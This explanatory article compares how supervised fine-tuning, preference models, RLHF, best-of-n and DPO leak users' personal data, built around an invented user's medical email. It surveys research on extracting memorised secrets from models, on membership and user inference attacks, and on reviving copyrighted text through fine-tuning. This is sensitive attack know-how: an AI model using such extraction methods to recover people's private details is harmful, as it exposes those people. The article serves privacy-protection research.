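# Training on users' choices between answers instead of their chat transcripts: what each leaks

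## Two ways to learn from users, and four ways to leak

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Pre-training on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, gives the model a general command of language. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to answer questions usefully. Conversations with real users are valuable for post-training because they show what people actually ask for. But they also contain names, addresses and diagnoses, and language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. A company can train its model to imitate the conversations, or it can train a second model to rank answers and use the rankings to guide the first model's training. Research on privacy in post-training compares what personal information each method leaks.

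In an invented example, Dana Whitlock has epilepsy, and a new drug leaves her drowsy in the mornings. She asks a chatbot to draft an email to her manager requesting later starts for a month. She explains the epilepsy and the drug in her prompt, and asks for the email to end with her name and phone number, 555-0142. The chatbot offers two drafts, both ending with her name and number. Draft A mentions the epilepsy, while draft B refers only to "a change in medication". Dana picks draft B, and the company now holds her prompt, both drafts and her choice.

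### Imitating the transcript

On the imitation route, the company treats Dana's prompt and draft B as an example of good behaviour and trains its model to produce that answer to that prompt. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It uses the same loss as pre-training, a loss being a number that measures how badly a model does on an example and that training tries to lower. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write out this next-token loss for a whole text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it becomes

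$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Training averages the loss over all examples, and the loss goes down only when the recorded tokens become more probable.

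Dana's own message usually doesn't count toward the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard practice of prompt masking, in which engineers exclude the user's tokens from the loss so that the model learns to predict replies but not queries. In a longer chat, they may count only the final reply or every reply.

Masking matters a lot for the phone number. Without it, the loss covers the place where Dana first types her digits, and nothing earlier in the text helps the model predict them. A blind guess would give the last four digits a probability of one in ten thousand, which adds about 9.2 to the loss. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the added loss to about 0.1, but the model can do this only by learning those particular digits. With masking, the digits count toward the loss only where draft B repeats them, and a model that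 is good at copying can take them from the prompt.

That weakens the pressure to store the number but may not remove it. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on synthetic financial documents and German hospital reports in which names appeared only in the inputs, not in the target answers. They could still extract names afterwards, although fine-tuning reduced the number they could extract for some models and datasets.

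### Ranking the answers

The ranking route starts from a preference pair: the prompt $x$, the answer Dana chose, $y_w$ (the winner), and the answer she rejected, $y_l$ (the loser). On many such pairs the company trains a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. This is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair is

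$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If draft B scores one point above draft A, the preference model gives Dana's choice of B a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the gap is three points, the loss falls to 0.05. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities and losses unchanged.

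So the preference model takes in everything Dana wrote, along with both drafts. Unlike the chatbot, it outputs one number per answer.

The model that writes the answers users see is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a fresh answer to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

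$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty is there because a preference model's scores are only trustworthy for answers like the ones in its training data, and a policy without the penalty can drift towards odd text that happens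 to score well.

Draft B does not appear in this objective. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point this out for their own set-up in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, where the reinforcement learning stage uses only the prompts and discards the recorded answers.

A company can also use the preference model without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes $n$ answers and the system shows the user the one that scores highest. This selection still shifts the output, and papers often give the resulting KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is an upper bound, not the exact value. For 16 answers, the bound is about 1.8.

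### Training the policy on the pairs themselves

Direct preference training drops the separate preference model. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective. For a given score function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

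where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for $r$, which gives $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy. Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the policy finds an answer more probable than the reference model does. The loss for one pair is then

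$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Each training step makes the recorded winner more likely and the recorded loser less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Draft B, including its signature, is back in the policy's own training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the key intuition for why DPO should be more exposed than PPO, where the final model never trains directly on the preference pairs.

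Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, drops the assumption that separate scores for each answer can replace comparisons between answers. Like DPO, it trains the policy on the recorded pairs, so it could leak Dana's text in the same way.

| Stage | What it takes in from Dana's chat | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The prompt and draft B, word for word | The policy, towards writing draft B |
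| Preference model training | The prompt, both drafts and the choice | The preference model, which outputs only scores |
| Reinforcement learning | At most the prompt, plus scores for new answers | The policy, towards answers that score well |
| Best-of-n | Nothing further | Only which answer the user sees |
| DPO and IPO | The prompt, both drafts and the choice | The policy, towards draft B relative to draft A |

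Even the prompt alone can reveal a lot. Dana's contains her name, her number and her diagnosis, and it asks for a signature, so any new answer that follows her instructions will end with hers. If that answer scores well, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce it. A company that wants to avoid this has to get the prompts for this stage from somewhere else.

### The supervised stage that comes first

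Rafailov and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF typically starts with supervised fine-tuning, and according to Lambert, modern models trained with RLHF always go through it. A pre-trained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. It has to learn the question-and-answer format before anyone can usefully compare its answers.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the preference model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Customers of OpenAI's test interface submitted all the reinforcement learning prompts and some of the others, and contractors wrote the rest. Contractors also wrote the answers that the model learned to imitate, so it trained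 on users' prompts without imitating their transcripts. The team filtered the training prompts for personally identifying information.

So "ranking only" accurately describes a system only if no user text goes into its supervised stage. Companies have other material for that stage. Tülu 3, for example, an openly documented recipe that Lambert helped write, uses about a million examples, mostly text generated by other models.

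The condition is easy to break later, because current recipes involve many rounds of training. In rejection sampling, a common technique, a model writes several answers to each prompt and is then fine-tuned to imitate the ones the preference model scores highest. If the prompts came from users, the answers may contain their details. Direct preference training can also involve imitation. When no suitable reference model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard stage, scores answers with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, and needs no preference model.

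### What can leak

The most familiar leak is repeated text, as when a stranger prompts the chatbot and it prints Dana's phone number. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) sorts such cases by how much the stranger has to supply. Memorisation is verbatim if the model produces the number when given the exact words that preceded it in training, associative if a suitable question containing Dana's name is enough, and extractable if a generic request for phone numbers produces Dana's.

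A match alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model may produce the right text without having trained on it. Pappu and colleagues give the example of a line of code that obviously needs a closing bracket. They count a text as memorised only if a model trained on it reproduces it and a control model not trained on it does not. They also accept near copies, with an edit distance of up to a tenth of the text's length.

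Detected membership is a weaker disclosure, but it can still do damage. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the company trained on it. They compute a score from the model's behaviour, such as how much probability it assigns to the text compared with another model, and classify the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. A model that never prints Dana's chat may still assign it a slightly higher probability than a similar chat it wasn't trained on. If the training set came from an epilepsy clinic's support line, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

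Feng and colleagues define two targets for attacks on preference data: a prompt with one of its answers, or the whole triple of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer. According to *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, both matter because feedback data may contain personal identifiers or one user's particular preferences.

The choice itself can also reveal private information. Dana preferred the draft that left out her epilepsy, which suggests that she has not told her manager. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists values, beliefs, tastes and habits among the things that choices can expose, and argues that rankings of many answers expose more than single comparisons. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines the threat as an adversary who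 sees the trained model and its intermediate versions and tries to work out which of two answers a given person preferred.

The person who chose between the answers may not be the person who wrote the prompt. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the answers, so a choice would reveal something about a contractor, while the text would reveal something about a customer. Which of them needs protecting depends on the data. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* notes that common research datasets pair public prompts with machine-written answers, and in those datasets the choice is the main private information.

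Dana's case is different, and so is the example in Cho and Sun (2026), *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. A 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease asks about switching drugs. The prompt contains no name, but the combination of details could identify the engineer, so Cho and Sun treat the prompt, both answers and the choice as one sensitive record. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, also says that hiding only the choice leaves the main source of leakage open when the text is sensitive.

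The remaining leak, exposure during collection and review, happens before any training, because someone has to store Dana's record and people may read it. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, who saw customers' prompts so they could rank the answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts occasionally touched on sensitive topics. Ranking has no built-in advantage over imitation here. If anything, it requires a longer record, which has to include the draft Dana turned down and her choice.

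The proposal is that a company should use chats like Dana's only to train a preference model, and keep them out of every stage in which the policy trains on recorded text. The preference model's scores would then steer the policy, through reinforcement learning or best-of-n, so that the chatbot learns which answers people like without repeating their personal information. Pappu and colleagues make a similar suggestion for code completion, that organisations could use highly valuable data in preference model training without large risks of leaking sensitive information.

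## How much models memorise when they imitate user text

Training on users' choices is worth the extra complexity only if imitation leaks a good deal. Researchers have measured this leakage since 2018, usually by fine-tuning a model on text that contains secrets and then trying to extract them. Results range from no detectable trace to the recovery of nearly a quarter of the personal identifiers in a dataset. Much of the variation depends on whether the model could have predicted the secret from the rest of the text.

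### Why a unique number gets stored

Fine-tuning adjusts a model most where its prediction was worst. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p-1$. The size of this derivative is 0.05 for a predictable word with $p=0.95$, but 0.9 for an unpredictable digit with $p=0.1$.

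Most words in Dana's email are easy to predict because thousands of other emails open, apologise and sign off in the same way. Her phone number is harder to predict when the model has nothing to copy it from, so training adjusts the model more to fit it. Each further pass over the data, or epoch, makes the number's digits more probable.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that a model can memorise a social security number from a single sentence in its training data. They added "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it, stopping when its loss on unseen text was lowest. When given the sentence up to "078-", the network completed the number. It had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorise the news articles, yet it memorised a number that was useless for predicting financial news. In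 further tests, weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not stop such memorisation.

### Canaries and the exposure score

A canary is an invented secret of this sort, placed in the training data as a test. The simplest way to check whether a model has memorised one is prefix prompting, in which the tester enters the words that came before the secret in training and looks at how the model continues. This misses partial memorisation, because training may move a secret number from the middle of the model's list of candidates to near the top while the model still prints something else.

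Carlini and colleagues devised the exposure score to catch this. Let $R$ be the set of values the secret could have taken, and sort them from most to least probable according to the model. If the true secret stands at position $\text{rank}$, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Suppose an attacker knows all of Dana's phone number except the last four digits, which leaves 10,000 possibilities. If the model puts the correct ending, 0142, in 100th place, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 100$, or about 6.6. An attacker who follows the model's ranking would find it in 100 guesses, compared with about 5,000 on average without the model. If the model ranks it first, the exposure is 13.29, the maximum. A number that wasn't in the training data will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

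The maximum score depends on the number of candidates, so a score of 10 is high for a four-digit code and low for a credit card number. Ranking first also doesn't guarantee that the model will print the secret. In one test the canary, a nine-digit number beginning with 2, ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. An attacker can still find the secret by searching through the most probable sequences. Carlini and colleagues' search algorithm found a nine-digit canary with about 100,000 queries.

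### What attackers got out of fine-tuned models

Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in the Enron emails, a collection of staff messages that US regulators published after the energy company collapsed. They trained a separate small model for each employee who had sent a social security or credit card number, and recovered three of ten such numbers. They found much less memorisation in Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which Google trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times among a billion or so training sequences reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction.

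*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) moved closer to current practice by fine-tuning GPT-2, a pre-trained model from OpenAI, on court judgments, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. It tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew nothing and sampled about four million tokens from the largest model in this test collected 23% of the personal identifiers in the court judgments and 7% of those in the emails. For the court judgments, about 30% of the identifiers in the output were real ones from the data. An attacker who had a sentence from the judgments with the name blanked out filled the blank correctly 18% of the time, rising to 70% when given a list of 100 candidates that included the right one.

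Fine-tuning increases memorisation on some tasks but not others. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models the opening of a training input and used a plagiarism detector to compare the output with the rest of the training inputs. The share of outputs with a match rose from 1.6% to 8.3% for a model tuned on medical dialogue, but stayed at 0.8% for one tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Their explanation is that a classifier needs only a few key words, while dialogue and summaries draw on the whole input. Nearly all of the rise in medical dialogue came from paraphrases, and exact copies stayed at about 0.02%. Patients describe similar complaints in similar words, so some of those matches may not reproduce any particular patient's text.

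A model can also give away that someone's writing was in the data without repeating any of it. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave the attacker $m$ texts by a person, none of them from the training set. The attacker then computes

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for a text and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the model before fine-tuning. A high average suggests that the model has picked up the person's habits. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Enron emails, 0.66 on news sites (treating each site as a user) and 0.56 on Reddit comments, where 0.5 is guessing. The Enron data had only 136 senders, each with a large share of the text, and Reddit had more than 5,000. Repeated phrases made detection easier. When the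 team inserted the same ten tokens into all of a Reddit user's comments, the AUROC rose to 0.65. Someone like Dana, who signs every email with the same name and number, supplies such a phrase without meaning to.

### Recall or completion

A model can output a correct personal detail without having memorised it, because the prompt may give it away. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* tests for this in 32 languages. Luo and colleagues measured the longest run of characters shared by each prompt and its target, as a fraction of the target's length. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. In those cases the prompt contained 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% where the model failed. When the overlap was below half, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers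 followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. The models also completed email addresses that were not in their training data, provided the prompt included the person's name and the address followed the usual firstname.lastname pattern.

Szep and colleagues tested seven models on private hospital reports that no public model should have seen. Given the 50 tokens before a name, the models still completed between 1 and 51 names each correctly before fine-tuning, and between 1 and 40 afterwards. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect when any name from the reports counted as a hit. One model with three billion parameters produced 558 different names before fine-tuning and 1,236 afterwards.

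But the objection does not explain the larger leaks. The random digits in a canary cannot be inferred from its prompt. Lukas and colleagues excluded every identifier that appeared in a large sample of the original GPT-2's output, and every blank that model could already fill. Luo and colleagues tested only what models memorise from pre-training, leaving fine-tuning for later work, and their models were small by present standards. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on Enron email addresses, after removing those that follow a common pattern based on the owner's name. The model produced 15.5% of the remaining 200 addresses and none of 100 invented ones.

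Extraction tests can also err in the other direction. They find only what known methods can reach, so they underestimate how much a model has stored, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation.

### When the secret is already in the prompt

The experiment closest to Dana's case came from OpenAI in October 2026. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned models to turn rough notes into polished emails. Each canary email ended with a name, an address and a four-digit code. Only the answer counted toward the loss, as in ordinary practice. In one version of the training data, the user's notes also contained the code, and in the other, "[redacted]" replaced it in the notes. The team then hid the code and measured exposure. They repeated the comparison on bank customers' queries, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from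 56% to over 91%, and on screenshots, with longer codes and a maximum exposure of 14.29.

| Model and task | Code visible in the training prompt | Code only in the training answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, emails | No detectable memory after 64 appearances | At or near the ceiling after 16 appearances |
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | Median exposure below 1.2 after 64 appearances | Median at the ceiling after 16 |
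| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | Median exposure 1.39 after 128 appearances | Median at the ceiling after 4 |

When the code was in the prompt, the models learned to copy it. When the testers swapped in a different code, the text models always reproduced the new one, and the screenshot model did so 91% of the time. Disguising the code, for instance by writing it in binary, generally gave results in between, with the model memorising more when the code was harder to work out.

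Dana's number is in her prompt and draft B repeats it, so a model trained on draft B with her prompt masked should memorise little of it. That weakens the argument for ranking, at least for repeated text. The protection disappears when the answer contains something the prompt does not. For example, a support bot might look up a customer's address and include it in a reply, and the company might save the reply without the lookup. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test training without masking, and the hospital names in Szep and colleagues' study show that even masked details can leak.

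### What raises and lowers the risk

Repetition is the best-documented factor in memorisation. In Lukas and colleagues' models, an identifier that occurred twice as often in the data leaked about twice as often, although some that occurred only once leaked too. In the OpenAI email test, codes missing from the prompt had a median exposure of about 4 after eight appearances and were often extractable after sixteen. But frequency is a poor guide to which names will leak, and it explained less than 24% of the variation in Szep and colleagues' data. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) about tenfold.

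How strongly a model memorises a canary also depends on the rest of the training data and on when the canary appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on canaries that each appeared four times and got a median exposure of 3.36. When they added other canaries that appeared more often, those appearing four times reached the exposure ceiling. In the email task, moving eight appearances from the start of training to the end raised exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In the bank task, where the learning rate shrank during training, late canaries were memorised least. A low score in a company's own canary test therefore may not hold for its next training run.

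Memorisation begins early in training. In Carlini and colleagues' news experiment, the canary was eight times more likely than chance after a single epoch, and its exposure peaked just as the loss on unseen text reached its minimum. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) found a later stretch of training in which the model stopped improving on unseen text but kept memorising. Training can stop before that stretch without making the model worse on unseen text. Stopping early enough to prevent memorisation is harder, because on the news sites Kandpal and colleagues' attack reached 95% of its final strength after 5% of the fine-tuning. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) also reports high memorisation before the best stopping point. It proposes watching for partial matches with training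 texts, since these tend to increase before a model repeats a text in full.

Larger models usually memorise more. Lukas and colleagues extracted 9% of the identifiers in the court data from the smallest GPT-2 and 23% from the largest they sampled, and Zeng and colleagues saw the same trend for dialogue and summaries. But Kandpal and colleagues' attack worked equally well on models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the hospital data, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names that models of 8 to 12 billion parameters produced, although the larger models produced more names to begin with.

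Companies often save money by training only some of a model's parameters, but this doesn't reliably protect privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues put 50 copies of a six-digit number into GPT-2's fine-tuning data. The maximum exposure for a number of that length is about 20. Training only the output layer led to exposures of 11 to 12, compared with 1 to 7 for training the whole model. Adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, led to exposures below 5 when they had 0.9 million parameters. With 7 million parameters, they led to an exposure of 14.5 on the Enron emails, worse than training only the output layer.

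### Removing duplicates and personal details

Removing repeated text reduces memorisation somewhat, as expected if repetition drives it. About 11% of the articles in Kandpal and colleagues' news data were exact copies of others from the same site, and deleting the copies lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59. But removing duplicate documents would not remove Dana's signature, which recurs in chats that are otherwise different. Limiting how much each user contributes worked better. For artificial users with a shared phrase in all their texts, the AUROC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents each to almost 0.5 with five. A company with millions of users could set such a limit and still have enough training data.

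To scrub the data, the company uses a program called a tagger to mark personal details such as names, places and numbers, then blanks them out before training. In Lukas and colleagues' court data, this cut extraction and reconstruction to 0%, and an attacker choosing among 100 candidates did no better than chance. An attacker could still often tell whether a sentence had been in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.82, down from 0.96.

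Those zeros understate the leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used taggers both to scrub the text and to decide what counted as a personal identifier. A name that the taggers missed would stay in the training data and never count as a leak. They cite recall on clinical records of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers. At 97% recall, 30,000 out of a million names would remain. Public taggers also miss descriptions that identify a person without naming them. Carlini and colleagues tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and deleting sentences on which they disagreed, but this missed some secrets too.

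The OpenAI result suggests that a partial scrub could lead to more memorisation than no scrub. If a scrubber removes Dana's number from her prompt but misses it in draft B, the training example becomes like the redacted ones, and the model can no longer copy the number from the prompt. A company that scrubs should check that it removes each detail from both sides of the conversation.

### Fine-tuning that revives older text

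Imitation can also expose text that was never in the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only Haruki Murakami's novels. They then gave the models summaries of books by other authors. They generated 100 outputs per summary and measured the share of each book's words that fell in runs of at least five words that also appeared in the outputs.

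Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7% and never matched more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the three models averaged 49%, and the longest match exceeded 460 words. About three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine, so the average overstates how complete the copying was. The models still reproduced long passages from some books. In GPT-4o's output, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*.

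Two comparisons indicate that the text came from pre-training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost no effect. The team also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with and without chat training. The version without it reproduced much of the books. The chat version reproduced very little until fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of the text back, which shows that chat training had made the text hard to reach without removing it.

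Popular novels exist online in many copies and a private message usually doesn't, so these rates are weak evidence of how often personal details would resurface. But such details can resurface. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite earlier work on recovering personal information that chat models rarely give out, including Chen, Tang and colleagues' *The Janus Interface* (2024). They also found that reinforcement learning on harmless facts revives memorised email addresses. If a company once trained a model on raw transcripts and now trains it further on rankings alone, the old transcripts may still be recoverable.

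## Theory: how much personal text a ranking can pass on

The case for ranking begins with how little information a choice contains. Dana's choice of draft B answers one either-or question, so it carries at most one bit. Ten thousand such choices carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, enough for about 200 words of plain text. The 20,000 drafts behind those choices would total 20 megabytes at 1,000 characters each.

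Most choices carry less than one bit, because people are partly predictable. If a preference model correctly gives one of two drafts a 73% chance of being picked, learning the person's choice adds 0.84 bits on average.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a formal version of this count. It measures how much information a learned score function holds about what people really want, and notes that the choice data must contain at least that many bits. A small set of choices can therefore teach a preference model only a little about people's wishes. This limit doesn't cover other personal information, such as Dana's phone number.

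### What the preference model can store

The one-bit count treats both drafts as already known. The preference model doesn't know them in advance, and it trains on every word. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen draft's score minus the rejected draft's score, and $\nabla_\phi$ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter. Dana's choice determines only which draft takes the plus sign, but everything inside the bracket depends on the full text of her prompt and both drafts. The preference model has ample capacity to store a phone number because engineers often build it from the supervised chatbot, as Rafailov and colleagues describe.

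In Dana's case, both drafts end with the number, so draft A cancels much of the increase that draft B would give to the number's score. If only the chosen draft had contained the number, training could have taught the preference model to give higher scores to answers that include it.

A number stored in the preference model can still leak if the company releases that model or someone steals it. But if the company takes its reinforcement learning prompts from somewhere else, the policy can learn the number only through that model's scores.

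### How much the scores pass on

The best-known estimate comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company argues that in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, each scored answer provides roughly one bit, however long it is, whereas imitation provides information in proportion to the number of tokens. In one of its experiments, the model being trained wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems, which would provide about 320,000 bits. The company estimates that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, provided 5.3 million bits.

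Thinking Machines tested the idea with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. Training three million added parameters, the minimum for standard LoRA on that model, worked as well on the maths tasks as full training.

This is weaker support for privacy than it may seem. The rewards recorded whether an answer was correct, whereas a preference model's score can take many values. A score stored in 16 bits can in principle carry 16 bits of information. The total of 320,000 bits could also hold more than 9,600 random ten-digit phone numbers, at 33.2 bits each.

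In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put a much tighter limit on what training could store by training only 13 parameters. These take up 26 bytes, enough to hold at most six ten-digit numbers. Reinforcement learning still raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Imitation reached 83% with the same 13 parameters and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

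Their explanation fits the privacy argument. When a policy writes many answers to the same problem, the details that don't affect the score vary at random, and their effects average out. A model that imitates a single example answer can't separate the method from incidental details, such as Dana's number in her email, so it learns both.

But Morris and colleagues tested only maths, and ordinary RLHF doesn't restrict training to 26 bytes. They also note that the model family they used may have seen similar problems during pre-training, in which case the tiny update partly brought out existing knowledge. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, generalises this explanation. It accepts that rewards carry few bits but argues that those bits all serve one goal, so they can change behaviour a great deal when the model is already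 close to that goal. By the same reasoning, a few bits might be enough to bring out a phone number that the model has almost memorised.

A policy-gradient method only reinforces text the policy has written, which protects an unknown number better than the bit count does. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, illustrates this with the task of memorising a random value between 1 and $N$. A model trained on the value itself needs a fixed number of examples, while one trained only on whether its guesses are right needs a number of attempts proportional to $N$. The post reports that 60 training runs matched this. For a ten-digit number, blind guessing would take about five billion attempts on average. A run with 320,000 answers, each containing a random guess, would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of producing the number.

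The search could be shorter if the preference model had memorised the number and gave a slightly higher score for each correct digit. The policy could then find the digits one at a time, in at most 100 attempts. There is no obvious reason why ordinary preference training would produce such a scoring rule, but the one-bit argument doesn't exclude it.

### Two caps on what the policy can say

It is possible to limit the policy's answers without knowing anything about what the preference model has stored. Best-of-n gives the simplest case. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model writes a particular answer $y$ to a prompt. Best-of-n can return $y$ only if it appears among the $n$ samples, so

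$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

The preference model can't add a secret to the samples, however highly it scores that secret. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves the same limit.

The exact probability depends on how the answer scores. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two answers have the same score, it equals

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F^n - (F-p)^n$$

where $F$ is the chance that a fresh answer scores no higher than $y$. For the highest-scoring answer, $F$ is 1 and the probability comes very close to $np$ when $p$ is small. A rare answer in the middle of the ranking, with $F$ at one half, becomes about 2,000 times less likely under best-of-16 than it was under the starting model. Selection therefore helps a secret get out only when the preference model scores it well.

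For reinforcement learning, the cap follows from the formula behind DPO, in which the best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Suppose every score lies between 0 and $R$. The exponential is then at most $e^{R/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ is the average of that exponential over the starting model's answers, so it is at least 1. It follows that

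$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this as a limit of $R/\beta$ on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Both caps also hold for groups of answers, such as all those that contain Dana's number, because one can add up the probabilities of the individual answers.

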